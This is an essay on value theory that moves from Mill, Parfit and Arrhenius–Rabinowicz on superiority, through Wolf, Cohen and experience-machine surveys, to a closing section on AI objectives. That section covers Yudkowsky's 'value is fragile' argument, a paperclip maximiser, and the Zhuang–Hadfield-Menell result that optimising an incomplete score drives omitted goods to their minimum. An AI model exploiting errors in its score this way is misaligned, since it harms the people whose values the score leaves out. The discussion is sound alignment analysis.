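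Mill faces the same difficulty if he thinks that a quality such as nobility makes one pleasure better than another. Michael Hauskeller defends him up to a point. Hedonists can accept that the pleasure of reading feels different in kind from any pleasure a pig has, and doesn't just have a different source. But a hedonist who also thinks the reader's pleasure is more valuable has to show that it is more valuable because it is more pleasurable.

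Even if Feldman's theory counts as hedonism, it still implies that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's, unless he also limits how much value can build up. If the pleasure of basking deserves only a tenth of full weight, the oyster must live ten times as long as it would at full weight to surpass Haydn. Only a weight of zero would prevent this, and a harmless pleasure hardly seems to deserve that.

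### How enough of one good can beat any amount of another

With most goods, enough of one can make up for less of another. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would change her mind if the Copenhagen trip were a few days longer. They define two kinds of exception. One good is weakly superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is strongly superior if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other.

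The British philosopher W. D. Ross held the strong view that no amount of pleasure could equal virtue. The philosopher James Griffin proposed a weaker view, that perhaps fifty years of life with love, understanding and achievement outrank any number of years barely worth living. Someone who chooses Haydn's life needs only a view like Griffin's, which allows that a few bars of a quartet may be worth less than a thousand years in the warm bath.

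Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain that a hedonist could adopt either kind of superiority in two ways. He could say that Haydn's life contains more pleasure than any oyster life, because mild pleasures never add up to so much. Or he could agree that a long enough oyster life contains more pleasure but hold that the value of that pleasure stays below a ceiling. The second hedonist cannot say that more pleasure is always better, but he can still say that only pleasure is good.

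### A sequence from Haydn to Muzak

Imagine 101 kinds of listening arranged in order. The first is listening to a superb performance of a Haydn quartet. In the next, the playing is very slightly worse. Later the music gets plainer, a little at a time, until the last kind is Muzak. Suppose that 1,000 hours of the first kind are better than any number of hours of Muzak.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that at least one kind in any such finite sequence must be weakly superior to the next. They assume that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. They also assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Their last assumption is that more hours of the same kind are always better than fewer.

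The sequence must contain a break, a step down that no number of extra hours can make up for. Suppose instead that extra hours could always make up for a step down, and that each step required ten per cent more time. Then 1,100 hours of the second kind would be as good as 1,000 hours of the first, 1,210 hours of the third would be as good as those, and so on. After a hundred steps, about 13.8 million hours of Muzak, or some 1,570 years of continuous listening, would be as good as the 1,000 hours of Haydn. This contradicts the assumption that no amount of Muzak could be as good. Requiring more time at each step would make the final number larger but still finite, so the contradiction would remain.

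This is awkward for the view. Each kind of listening is almost as good as the one before, yet somewhere in the sequence, perhaps where a student quartet's cellist becomes slightly duller, some number of hours with the better cellist must be better than any number with the duller one. Parfit noted that Mozart and Muzak seem to belong to different categories, but that Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* and then a worse one. He admitted that ranking the best things above any amount of the nearly best seemed "at times, crazy".

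The break may be less dramatic than it sounds, because it doesn't require an infinite difference in value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three types of object. The first object of each type is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further object of the same type adds half as much as the last. Any number of objects of the third type are worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so one object of the first type beats them all. Objects of the second type can total almost 6, so enough of them can beat one object of the first type, and enough of the third can beat one of the second. The breaks between neighbouring types are only weak. For example, two objects of the first type are worth 7.5, which no number of the second can reach.

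The example works only because repeated goods add less and less. Many people assume instead that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good can't make the whole worse. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) proves that this assumption, together with comparability and transitivity, removes the difference between the two kinds of superiority. Suppose that 1,000 hours of Haydn are better than any amount of Muzak, but that a million hours of Muzak are at least as good as one hour of Haydn. If we replace the Haydn hours one at a time, each with a million hours of Muzak, no replacement makes things worse. A billion hours of Muzak are therefore at least as good as the 1,000 hours of Haydn, which contradicts the first supposition.

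Under Cato's assumptions, anyone who thinks that enough Haydn is better than any amount of Muzak must also think that a single hour of Haydn is better than any amount of Muzak. They must also accept that, somewhere in the sequence, one hour of a performance is better than any number of hours of an almost identical performance. That is much harder to believe than Griffin's modest claim about fifty good years.

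### Accepting the break or blurring it

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks philosophers have worried too much about such breaks. He discusses populations in which everyone has the same welfare. Suppose that for any population there is some lower level of welfare at which a larger population would be better. Repeating this step need not lead to lives barely worth living, because the levels could run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, falling at every step but never going below 50.

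A finite sequence that does reach the bottom must cross the limit somewhere, and at that step no increase in numbers is enough. Broome accepts this, and thinks people resist it because they confuse two claims. The first is that for every population there is some loss of welfare small enough for extra people to make up for it. The second is that there is one fixed size of loss that extra people can make up for in any population. Only the second rules out a limit, and Broome doubts that intuition can distinguish them. He may be right about populations. With the duller cellist, though, the difference is small and easy to picture, and many people will still feel that enough extra hours should make up for it.

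Others hope that vagueness will make the break easier to accept. Theron Pummer, on the Practical Ethics blog, describes a sequence of populations in which each is a hundred times larger than the last and has 99.9 per cent of its quality of life. After about 4,600 steps, quality falls to one per cent of where it began. Pummer suggests that many of these steps may be only 99 per cent determinately better, much as a man with slightly thinning hair might be 99 per cent determinately not bald. Over enough steps, these small shortfalls could add up, so that it is far from determinate that the last population is better than the first. Pummer doesn't claim that this is much more plausible than the view that one of the steps is simply not an improvement.

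Broome replies that a break that is hard to find need not be vague. If each coin in a row is lighter than the one before by less than any scale can detect, there is still a last coin that weighs more than the average, although nobody could pick it out.

Parfit gives up the assumption that goods are always precisely comparable. A career as a fairly successful writer might be neither better nor worse than a career as a doctor, and the same might be true of a slightly more successful writing career, even though that career is better than the first. So "not worse than" isn't transitive when comparisons are imprecise. Parfit applies this to people who stop developing at different ages. Enough of the best lives of people who stopped developing at 12 might be no worse than the best adult lives, and enough of the best lives of people who stopped at 11 might be no worse than those. The same could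 hold at each younger age, even though the best adult lives are better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures.

This spreads the difference over many steps, but it doesn't remove every break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that even if some options aren't comparable, there must be a step at which no amount of the lower good is better than a certain amount of the higher. Parfit accepts something similar when he says that a larger population with slightly lower quality of life would be at most imprecisely as good. He also holds that extra good lives never lose value as their number grows. *Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) objects that this turns his view into a much stronger one, and that imprecision doesn't prevent it.

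Accepting the break seems the most straightforward of these replies. Anyone who finds even the blurred break that Parfit allows incredible should probably give up superiority, and with it the verdict on Haydn. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that giving up superiority may be better for pleasures that differ only slightly in intensity. They find breaks less troubling in theories that count several things besides pleasure as good, so superiority may suit pluralists better than it suited Mill.

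### Whether the view is elitist

Mill's judges have had the chance to enjoy poetry and philosophy, and it isn't surprising if they rank their own pleasures highest. That is a reason to distrust their ranking, though it doesn't show they are wrong. Mill's explanation of why people lose higher tastes also gives him a reason to want shorter working hours and better schools for everyone.

Parfit distinguishes elitism from what he calls perfectionism. Elitists care most about how the best-off people fare, a view he rejects as morally monstrous. Perfectionists care about the best things in life, whoever has them. The people who enjoy the best things may not be the best off, because someone who dies young can have enjoyed better things than an old man and still have had a worse life overall.

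The distinction is fair, but perfectionism can still require the worst-off to give up a great deal. In one of Parfit's examples, a small group lives at level 200 and a million times as many people live at level 1. In a second world, everyone lives at level 2. The second world has almost twice as much total welfare, distributed equally, but Parfit thinks it is worse because it has no art, science, deep love or moral goodness.

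He suggests that someone could agree with this ranking and still hold that we ought to bring about the equal world. Separating what is best from what we should do makes the view more humane. It also means a civilisation planning its future couldn't act on the ranking alone, because protecting the best things might wrong the people who are made worse off as a result.

### Repeating the best kind

Accepting superiority gives a civilisation a reason not to fill the galaxy with oysters or Muzak, but not yet a reason to want rich experiences that differ from one another. If the best possible evening involves a great painting, with the wonder and doubt that Kraut describes, the civilisation could produce that evening a trillion times, and each copy would be as rich as the first. Kraut complains that the child's life of cake is too narrow, but this complaint wouldn't apply to copies of a whole human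 life.

Feldman's adjustment doesn't help either, because a painting that deserves admiration once seems to deserve it again. Parfit does say that losing Mozart's music might make a change for the worse, even if the change greatly benefits people. But if Mozart is better than Haydn, a ranking by quality gives no reason to keep Haydn when the same resources could go to more Mozart. To justify keeping Haydn, Parfit would have to say that the loss of something excellent and different matters even when something better replaces it.

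The example with values of 5, 3 and 2 gives a reason for variety if each type loses value only through repetition of its own type. After two objects of the first type, a third adds 1.25, while the first object of the second type adds 3. But this reason depends on the further assumption that repeated goods add less value, which is not part of the claim that some goods are better in kind. For lives, however, Parfit holds that the value added by each extra good life never diminishes. Unless he made an exception for copies, he would have to count the billionth copy of the best life as adding as much as the first.

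## The view that art, knowledge and culture are good in themselves

Mill and Kraut both think a painting is good because of the experience it gives viewers. Other philosophers think a painting, a proof or a tradition can be good in itself, and that people benefit from it because it is already good.

G. E. Moore defended an extreme form of this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick had said that it would be irrational to aim at beauty nobody could ever contemplate. Moore replied by imagining two worlds that nobody ever sees. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it clearly better for the beautiful world to exist.

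A reader has to picture the mountains to judge the case, though, and may simply be enjoying the picture. Later in the same book, Moore himself wrote that the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects, and that beauty that no one sees has little or no value. By the time of *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything without consciousness could be good in itself.

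Moore could still say that beauty matters, because he believed in what he called organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. One example is a person's rapt attention to a painting. A civilisation that agreed with the later Moore would build galleries and make sure people visited them, but it wouldn't make art on an uninhabited moon where no one would see it.

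### Lists of goods and human nature

Moore asked what makes a world good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed a related view about welfare, which he called the objective list theory. It holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. His examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty.

A hedonist may ask why knowledge counts as good in itself when many other things don't. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka answers in *Perfectionism* (1993) that a good life develops the capacities fundamental to human nature, including physical powers and the capacities to form well-grounded beliefs and carry out plans. He also argues that knowledge is worth more when it explains more. A law of physics explains many other facts, while the number of grains of sand on a beach explains almost nothing. Similarly, an achievement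 is worth more if it requires organising many smaller aims over a long time, so building a cathedral ranks above making a bed.

Bramble, in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, raises two problems for perfectionist theories of welfare. First, he asks why human nature should consist of intelligence and sympathy rather than cruelty and greed. Hurka can reply that he counts only properties essential to being human, and a person without greed is still human. The second problem seems harder to answer. A cow can fully develop its nature without ever appreciating music, and this seems bad for the cow. If so, the value of music can't come from the listener's nature.

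The difficulty grows if a civilisation can redesign minds, because it could create beings whose nature is to sort buttons and who all fulfil that nature perfectly. Hurka could say that sorting buttons has little value because it involves little knowledge or organisation. But he would then be ranking natures by a standard that doesn't come from any of them. In *The Best Things in Life* (2011), he simply discusses pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and love as separate goods.

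### Whether great art has to benefit anyone

Wolf (2010) argues in *Good-for-nothings* that good art doesn't owe its value to the benefits it brings. Her main example is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. If Dou had become a chemist, he might have been just as happy, and there were so many fine painters at the time that the people who bought and studied his work would have found other paintings just as rewarding. Perhaps nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf still thinks it would have been a great shame.

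Wolf grants that Dou's paintings benefit people in the ordinary sense, in which a man who saves a drowning child benefits the child even if another swimmer would have done it. In what she calls the robust sense, a thing is good for someone only if that person would have been worse off without it. Dou's paintings may not be good for anyone in this sense, and Wolf doesn't think we need to find out before we admire them.

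Wolf's other argument compares *Middlemarch* with *The Da Vinci Code*. Many people seem to enjoy the thriller more, so it would be the better book if a book's value depended on how much enjoyment it gave. *Middlemarch* might be better because it exercises the mind and teaches more, but people also learn from baseball statistics and celebrity gossip, and Wolf asks why only some kinds of learning count as an improvement. She thinks the explanation has to start with the novel's excellence, and that reading it is good for people because it puts them in touch with something good.

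Wolf rejects Moore's view that beauty has value even if no one can ever see it. She accepts that a great painting wouldn't be worth saving if it were in a vault that would destroy it as soon as anyone tried to get in. If humanity had died out, she says, the loss of the Louvre would be no further cause for regret. She thinks a work has value only if someone could appreciate it, but she doesn't think appreciating something is the same as benefiting from it. She admits she can't explain what is good about beauty if not that it benefits us.

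Bramble tries to explain all this in terms of welfare. He argues that almost every great work suits some people better than any substitute would. If the singer Joanna Newsom had never taken up the harp, he says, he would have heard somebody else on the radio, and his life would have contained less joy. Dou's keenest admirers would probably also have had less joy without his work.

He also thinks that people who fully understand *Middlemarch* get more pleasure from it than thrillers can give. Thrills are easy to notice, but the deepest pleasures may not be. He cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell and only then realised how much it had added to his life. The example shows that people can overlook their own pleasures. But Dan Brown's readers could be overlooking some of theirs too, so the example gives no particular reason to think that George Eliot's readers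 get more pleasure.

Bramble's most original suggestion is that a pleasure adds little or nothing to a person's lifetime welfare if it is no different in quality from pleasures they have already had. He uses this to explain what is wrong with the life of a farmer who grows corn to feed hogs to buy land to grow more corn. The farmer may never tire of his pleasures, but they are always the same. Great art gives people pleasures they can't get elsewhere. Someone who enjoys porridge every morning can still have good reason to eat it, because it may put her in the right mood for new things.

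This differs greatly from Bentham's view that equal amounts of pleasure count equally. It also applies only within a single life, so it gives no reason to object to hedonium made up of separate minds that each have one hour of intense pleasure.

Bramble's best argument against Wolf involves a painting buried where people could find it but never will. It seems no more worth preserving than the one in the vault, although people are capable of appreciating it. This suggests that a painting's value depends on whether anyone actually sees it, and Bramble thinks the natural explanation is that the value lies in the experience. Wolf could reply that a painting needs viewers without getting its value from them, much as a joke needs listeners but is funny because of how it is written. Bramble considers this kind of reply possible but unappealing, since it doesn't explain why the experience is needed.

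Even if Bramble is right about the buried painting, pleasure may not be the only good. Like Kraut, van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, finds other goods within experience, such as novelty, compassion and aesthetic value, so long as the person enjoys the experience. His example is a viewer who watches *Scenes from a Marriage*, Ingmar Bergman's painful film about a couple separating, instead of a cheerful comedy. Most people would say she gives up some pleasure for something moving. If every valuable experience counted as pleasure, she would only be trading one pleasure for another.

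### The experience machine

If welfare lies wholly in experience, a perfect illusion could be as good for a person as real life. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines that scientists can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience she wants. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really making friends or writing a great novel. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them.

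Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but there is no answer to whether someone in the machine's tank is brave or kind. We may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In a 1989 version, in which the user plugs in for life, he added that few of us would wish our children a happy life that depended on friends and a spouse who secretly despised them. He held that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it.

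The argument addresses theories about what is good for a person. It gives no reason to prefer a varied world to a uniform one, because a machine could offer endless variety, and a world of identical minds could be free of illusion. It also doesn't apply to every simulated life. The tank produces the feeling of having written a novel, but no novel. But people who lived in a simulated world and composed music for one another would really be making something.

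### Asking people whether they would plug in

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, asked undergraduates new to the subject whether they would leave a simulated life, rather than whether they would enter one. He told them that somebody had plugged their brains into a machine by mistake and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, compared with 13 per cent when told that they were really in a maximum security prison. The students split evenly when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

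De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reports evidence of the same bias in ordinary life. In one experiment, researchers rewarded each student with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then let them swap. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

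The Monaco result is hard to explain if people care only about pleasure and reality, since leaving the machine seems to offer both. But each version had only about 24 participants, and the bias may now have favoured the machine, because the students were used to it. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He first gave Nozick's original offer to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. He gave other students a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing.

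Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside any effect on his family and friends. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's offer. Weijers's later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), breaks down this difference of about 40 percentage points. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could explain more than the last 12 points, though probably not the whole difference.

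Bramble (2016) argues in *The Experience Machine* that the bias may not matter to Nozick's objection. Even if people refuse the machine out of fear or habit, Nozick needs only the judgment that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone. But Weijers asked a similar question about Boris, and a small majority said the machine would be best.

Those students needn't have been hedonists, since they may have thought that reality was good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure was better. To test this, Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose reality. Rowland gave them no option to say that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*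 also points out that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality here, since doing so means giving up no happiness. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared responses to a short version of Nozick's machine scenario with responses to a pill that provides similarly pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Pills are more familiar than the machine, which may explain part of the difference. The pill also changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it can keep her real friends and write a real novel. A pluralist would expect more people to accept extra pleasure if they can keep these other goods.

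Another philosopher, Basil Smith, thinks that what looks like status quo bias may be a reasonable wish to keep particular people and places. Weijers's talk gives this some support. When he offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a single-person machine, 42 per cent thought it best to accept. He told a different group of 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the participants chose, and 68 per cent accepted. The machine was no better, but staying in reality no longer meant staying with the people they loved. Nearly a third still chose reality.

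Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* found evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from biases in judging the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers he tested gave inconsistent answers across different versions of the thought experiment and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still cites status quo bias and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

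In a study closer to the choice between whole futures, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no other experience. Only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that we should want to achieve. The participants may have been imagining boredom or drug addiction, which the scenario rules out. Their answers also don't show what they thought was missing, because this world lacks friendship, knowledge, art and variety.

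### Keeping what already exists

Smith suggests that people may be right to hold on to what they have. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general form of this idea in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with slightly better ones, because valuing a thing means valuing that particular thing and not just the amount of value it contains. If a town demolishes a fine chapel to build a slightly finer one, it gains some beauty, but in Cohen's view it fails to value the old chapel as it should. He distinguished this from personal attachment, which might lead a parishioner to love the chapel because she was married there.

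Cohen's reason for keeping something doesn't depend on variety. In his view, a town with thirty chapels in much the same style could still have reason to keep each of them. His reason for keeping an original also doesn't apply to a perfect replica made after the original is gone, however valuable the replica is.

Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify replacement, which weakens the view over long periods. Suppose a civilisation keeps each building until it could put up one at least 50 per cent better, and the best possible design improves by 5 per cent a year. A new building would be 48 per cent better after eight years and 55 per cent better after nine, so the civilisation would replace the old one after nine years. Cohen gave no such figure, but any fixed percentage would eventually lead to replacement if designs kept improving at that rate. However, old and new need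 to compete only when they require the same land, materials or attention.

In *Immigration and the Significance of Culture* (2007), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that it would be hard to make sense of people who valued things but saw no reason to sustain them. His *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) asks readers to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. They would still live out their full lives, but he expects that many would see much less point in trying to cure cancer or even in writing books. What people value now seems to depend partly on their belief that others will carry it on.

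Scheffler also distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. A man in Lisbon might believe that Mongolian throat singing is valuable without caring about it. He wouldn't be inconsistent if he did nothing to preserve it, but it would be puzzling if a singer who claimed to value it didn't care if it disappeared. Cohen thinks the singing itself gives people a reason to preserve it, including the man in Lisbon.

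### Whether preservation is only a bias

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. There may be a good explanation, such as the burden of changing it or the risk of unexpected harm. Without one, we have reason to suspect bias.

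Suppose one town has a wooden theatre and another has an equally good brick one. A builder offers to replace each with a slightly improved theatre of the other kind. Both towns refuse, and this can't be because each already has the better kind. Cohen's explanation is that each town would have to destroy a particular valuable building. But a town that merely disliked change would also refuse, so we can't tell from their refusals which explanation is correct.

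Preserving what already exists can require action. Suppose demolition of the wooden theatre will begin on Friday unless the council votes to stop it. A general preference for letting things take their course gives a reason to allow the demolition, while Cohen's view gives a reason to stop it. If people who have never visited the town also think the council should intervene, neither a preference for inaction nor personal attachment explains their judgment very well. They may simply dislike destruction, but that is closer to what Cohen is defending.

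A thing's history also matters more in some cases than in others. The students who kept their mugs had owned them only briefly, and it is hard to believe that a new mug ought to be preserved. There is a stronger case for preserving a theatre where people have performed for three centuries. Cohen's view is therefore more convincing for some things than for others, although he meant it to cover anything valuable that exists.

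The test does little to challenge Scheffler's account of valuing. A woman who wants her church's choral tradition to last may have no wish to revive the one it replaced in 1650, as he would expect, since she values only the current one. But it doesn't follow that the future would be worse without her tradition. If it disappeared, later singers would value whatever they had inherited and want that to last. To support a claim about the best future, Scheffler's account needs a further premise, perhaps that the hopes of people now alive still count after their deaths.

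### Works, appreciation and new creation

Preserving a culture can mean keeping its existing works and traditions, people's ability to appreciate them, or the possibility of creating new ones. These aims usually support one another, as when musicians who know old songs write new ones, but they can conflict.

The people of an imaginary island have a sung epic that lasts forty hours. A child needs four years to learn the old language and follow the music. Learning to compose in a new style also takes four years, and it trains the ear so differently that the epic becomes hard to follow. Each child has time for at most one of these courses. If the islanders record the epic perfectly and teach neither course, they keep the work, but soon nobody understands it. If they teach every child the epic, they keep an audience but gain no composers. If they teach every child to compose, they may get wonderful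 new music, but their grandchildren will not understand the epic.

They could divide the children between the two courses, but would still have to decide how many should take each. Wolf's remarks about the vault suggest that recordings are worth little unless somebody can appreciate them. Scheffler would expect today's singers to want successors, not just an archive. Cohen's principle favours keeping the epic unless the new music is likely to be much better.

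Technology could sharpen the conflict. Suppose the islanders could alter their brains to follow a thousand voices at once, but would then find the epic as monotonous as a dripping tap. They could create and enjoy far more than before, but would no longer appreciate anything they had already made.

Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A later generation could learn to appreciate the epic again from good recordings and a grammar of the language, but nobody could bring it back if every copy and every singer were lost. The islanders therefore have a reason to make the recordings first, whatever they decide to teach. They could also start training composers later, but they would never know what an earlier generation might have written.

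## The objection to optimising a single reward

Moore, Wolf and Cohen each name something that a good future might need besides pleasure. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that leaving one such thing out of a powerful mind's goals could make the future almost worthless, even if the goals included nearly everything else that people care about.

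His main example is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this one. It spends the rest of time, across all the space it can reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience". The experience could be an evening of friendship, music and understanding that anyone would be glad to have once.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind values the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it discovers anything, so it becomes its own experience machine. Another makes real discoveries but doesn't value consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether the second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be disastrous, not that this is true of every value.

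### Which repetition is acceptable

Yudkowsky objects to only some kinds of repetition. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he points out that nobody should want to get bored with breathing. Breathing and cell division allow very little variation, and more interesting activities depend on them. He also accepts repetition in very general habits, such as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. A physicist who grew tired of that habit and started believing anonymous posts on the internet would make fewer discoveries.

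He wants novelty at the levels in between. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever is repetitive, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. As a first approximation, he counts something as novel if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't cover.

This definition leaves open whose earlier insights count. If only a mind's own insights counted, there would be no objection to a trillion identical minds each working out calculus, as with Bramble's view of repeated pleasures. Yudkowsky seems to want more, because he hopes alien civilisations might be worth touring, with each new piece of art unlike those a visitor has already seen. He therefore needs a standard that applies to a whole civilisation. The ordinary human dislike of boredom doesn't clearly support such a standard, because it concerns what one person has already done.

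### Why an optimiser stops exploring

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the view that any intelligent agent would share something like boredom. Many people hold this view because an agent that never tried anything new would miss better ways of reaching its goals. The page lists it among the common arguments for rushing to build superintelligence.

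Yudkowsky agrees that a capable agent would explore, but he thinks it would do so only as a means to more reward. Suppose a diner is staying in a town for a while and wants the highest total score for her meals. Her favourite restaurant scores 8 out of 10. Any untried restaurant has a one in five chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 4, so the average is 5.2. By trying one tonight, she loses an average of 2.8 points. If it turns out to be a 10, she gains 2 points on every later evening, so her expected gain is 0.4 points per remaining evening. Trying it raises her expected total only if she has more than seven evenings left after tonight. Once she finds a 10, she never tries anywhere else, however long she stays. A diner who valued novelty for its own sake might choose a new restaurant even on her last night.

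Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest materials and make paperclips. As further research brings smaller improvements, it does less research and makes more paperclips, always by the best method it has found. Aliens who wanted excitement but not novelty might similarly leave the search for a more exciting video game to machines without feelings, and play the best one found so far.

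Exploration might remain useful for much longer if there were rivals, because each would have to keep adapting to the others. But they would explore whatever helped them compete, such as weapons or factory designs. Competition would not require many kinds of music or friendship unless these gave someone an advantage. In Bostrom's solved world, even the search for better factories would mostly be over.

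### How an omitted good disappears

Boredom is one case of a general problem with incomplete goals. Suppose a museum has 48 staff, who can put on exhibitions, teach schoolchildren or repair old objects. If n people do one of these jobs, they produce √n units of value, so each extra person adds less than the one before. The best plan is to put 16 people in each job, which produces 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 units.

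The museum's funders start paying it according to a score that counts exhibitions and teaching but not repairs. A director who cares only about the score moves all the repairers into the other two jobs, leaving 24 people in each. The score rises from 8 to about 9.8, while the total value falls from 12 to about 9.8.

A director with nothing against repairs could still move the last repairer, because the score includes the roughly 0.1 units of value she would add to exhibitions or teaching but leaves out the whole unit she was producing through repairs. Variety would disappear in the same way if a civilisation scored futures by their pleasure, friendship and knowledge, and if making lives different from one another used resources that could raise the score elsewhere.

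Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which matter to some person. The person's utility is continuous and increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so more of any attribute leaves less room for the others, and each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot a score that increases with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then gradually changes the world, within these limits, until the score is as high as possible.

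If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the score by reducing a missing attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes. The proof assumes that the missing attribute competes for resources with those in the score, so it wouldn't apply to variety that arose as a by-product of something else and needed no extra resources.

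Optimising an incomplete score can make things better before it makes them worse. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can go below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The score rises the whole time, from 2 to about 14.1, so a designer who watched only the score wouldn't notice the fall in utility.

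Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation can eventually push utility below any given level. This requires that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The museum doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't have fewer than zero repairers. Even its worst plan for raising the score keeps more than four-fifths of the value.

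Variety also has a lower limit, because nothing is more uniform than exact copies. The model therefore explains why an optimiser might eliminate variety, but doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim that this would leave "almost nothing of worth". That would follow only if the other goods depended on variety for most of their value, as they would if the value of a future were the product of several factors rather than their sum.

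### Whether small errors ruin everything

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, the AI researcher Katja Grace questions how fragile value is. She observes that the usual examples of this fragility leave out something important, such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces may still model them imperfectly, but the faces it produces usually look like faces. Grace expects that a system trained on many examples of human flourishing would similarly get much closer to describing it than someone writing a list.

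Grace's comparison works best for a system that produces typical examples. A system that searches all possible images for the one most face-like by its own measure might find a bizarre pattern that scores highly because of mistakes in the measure. One of her readers similarly worries that a maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality.

Whether an error is small depends on which outcomes one checks. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, mentions the reassuring result that if a score is never wrong by more than some amount ε in any situation, perfectly optimising it loses at most 2ε at each step. This is because the score can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε.

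The museum's score doesn't meet this condition for any small ε. Suppose the funders add 4 to it as a fixed allowance for repairs. The score is now exactly right for every plan with 16 repairers. If the museum has always had 16, the funders could check years of records without finding a mistake. But the score is wrong by 4 for a plan with no repairers, and the director chooses that plan.

Carlsmith describes the general worry that a slightly wrong measure of value may track real value well among familiar options but diverge from it in the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. He doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two would diverge.

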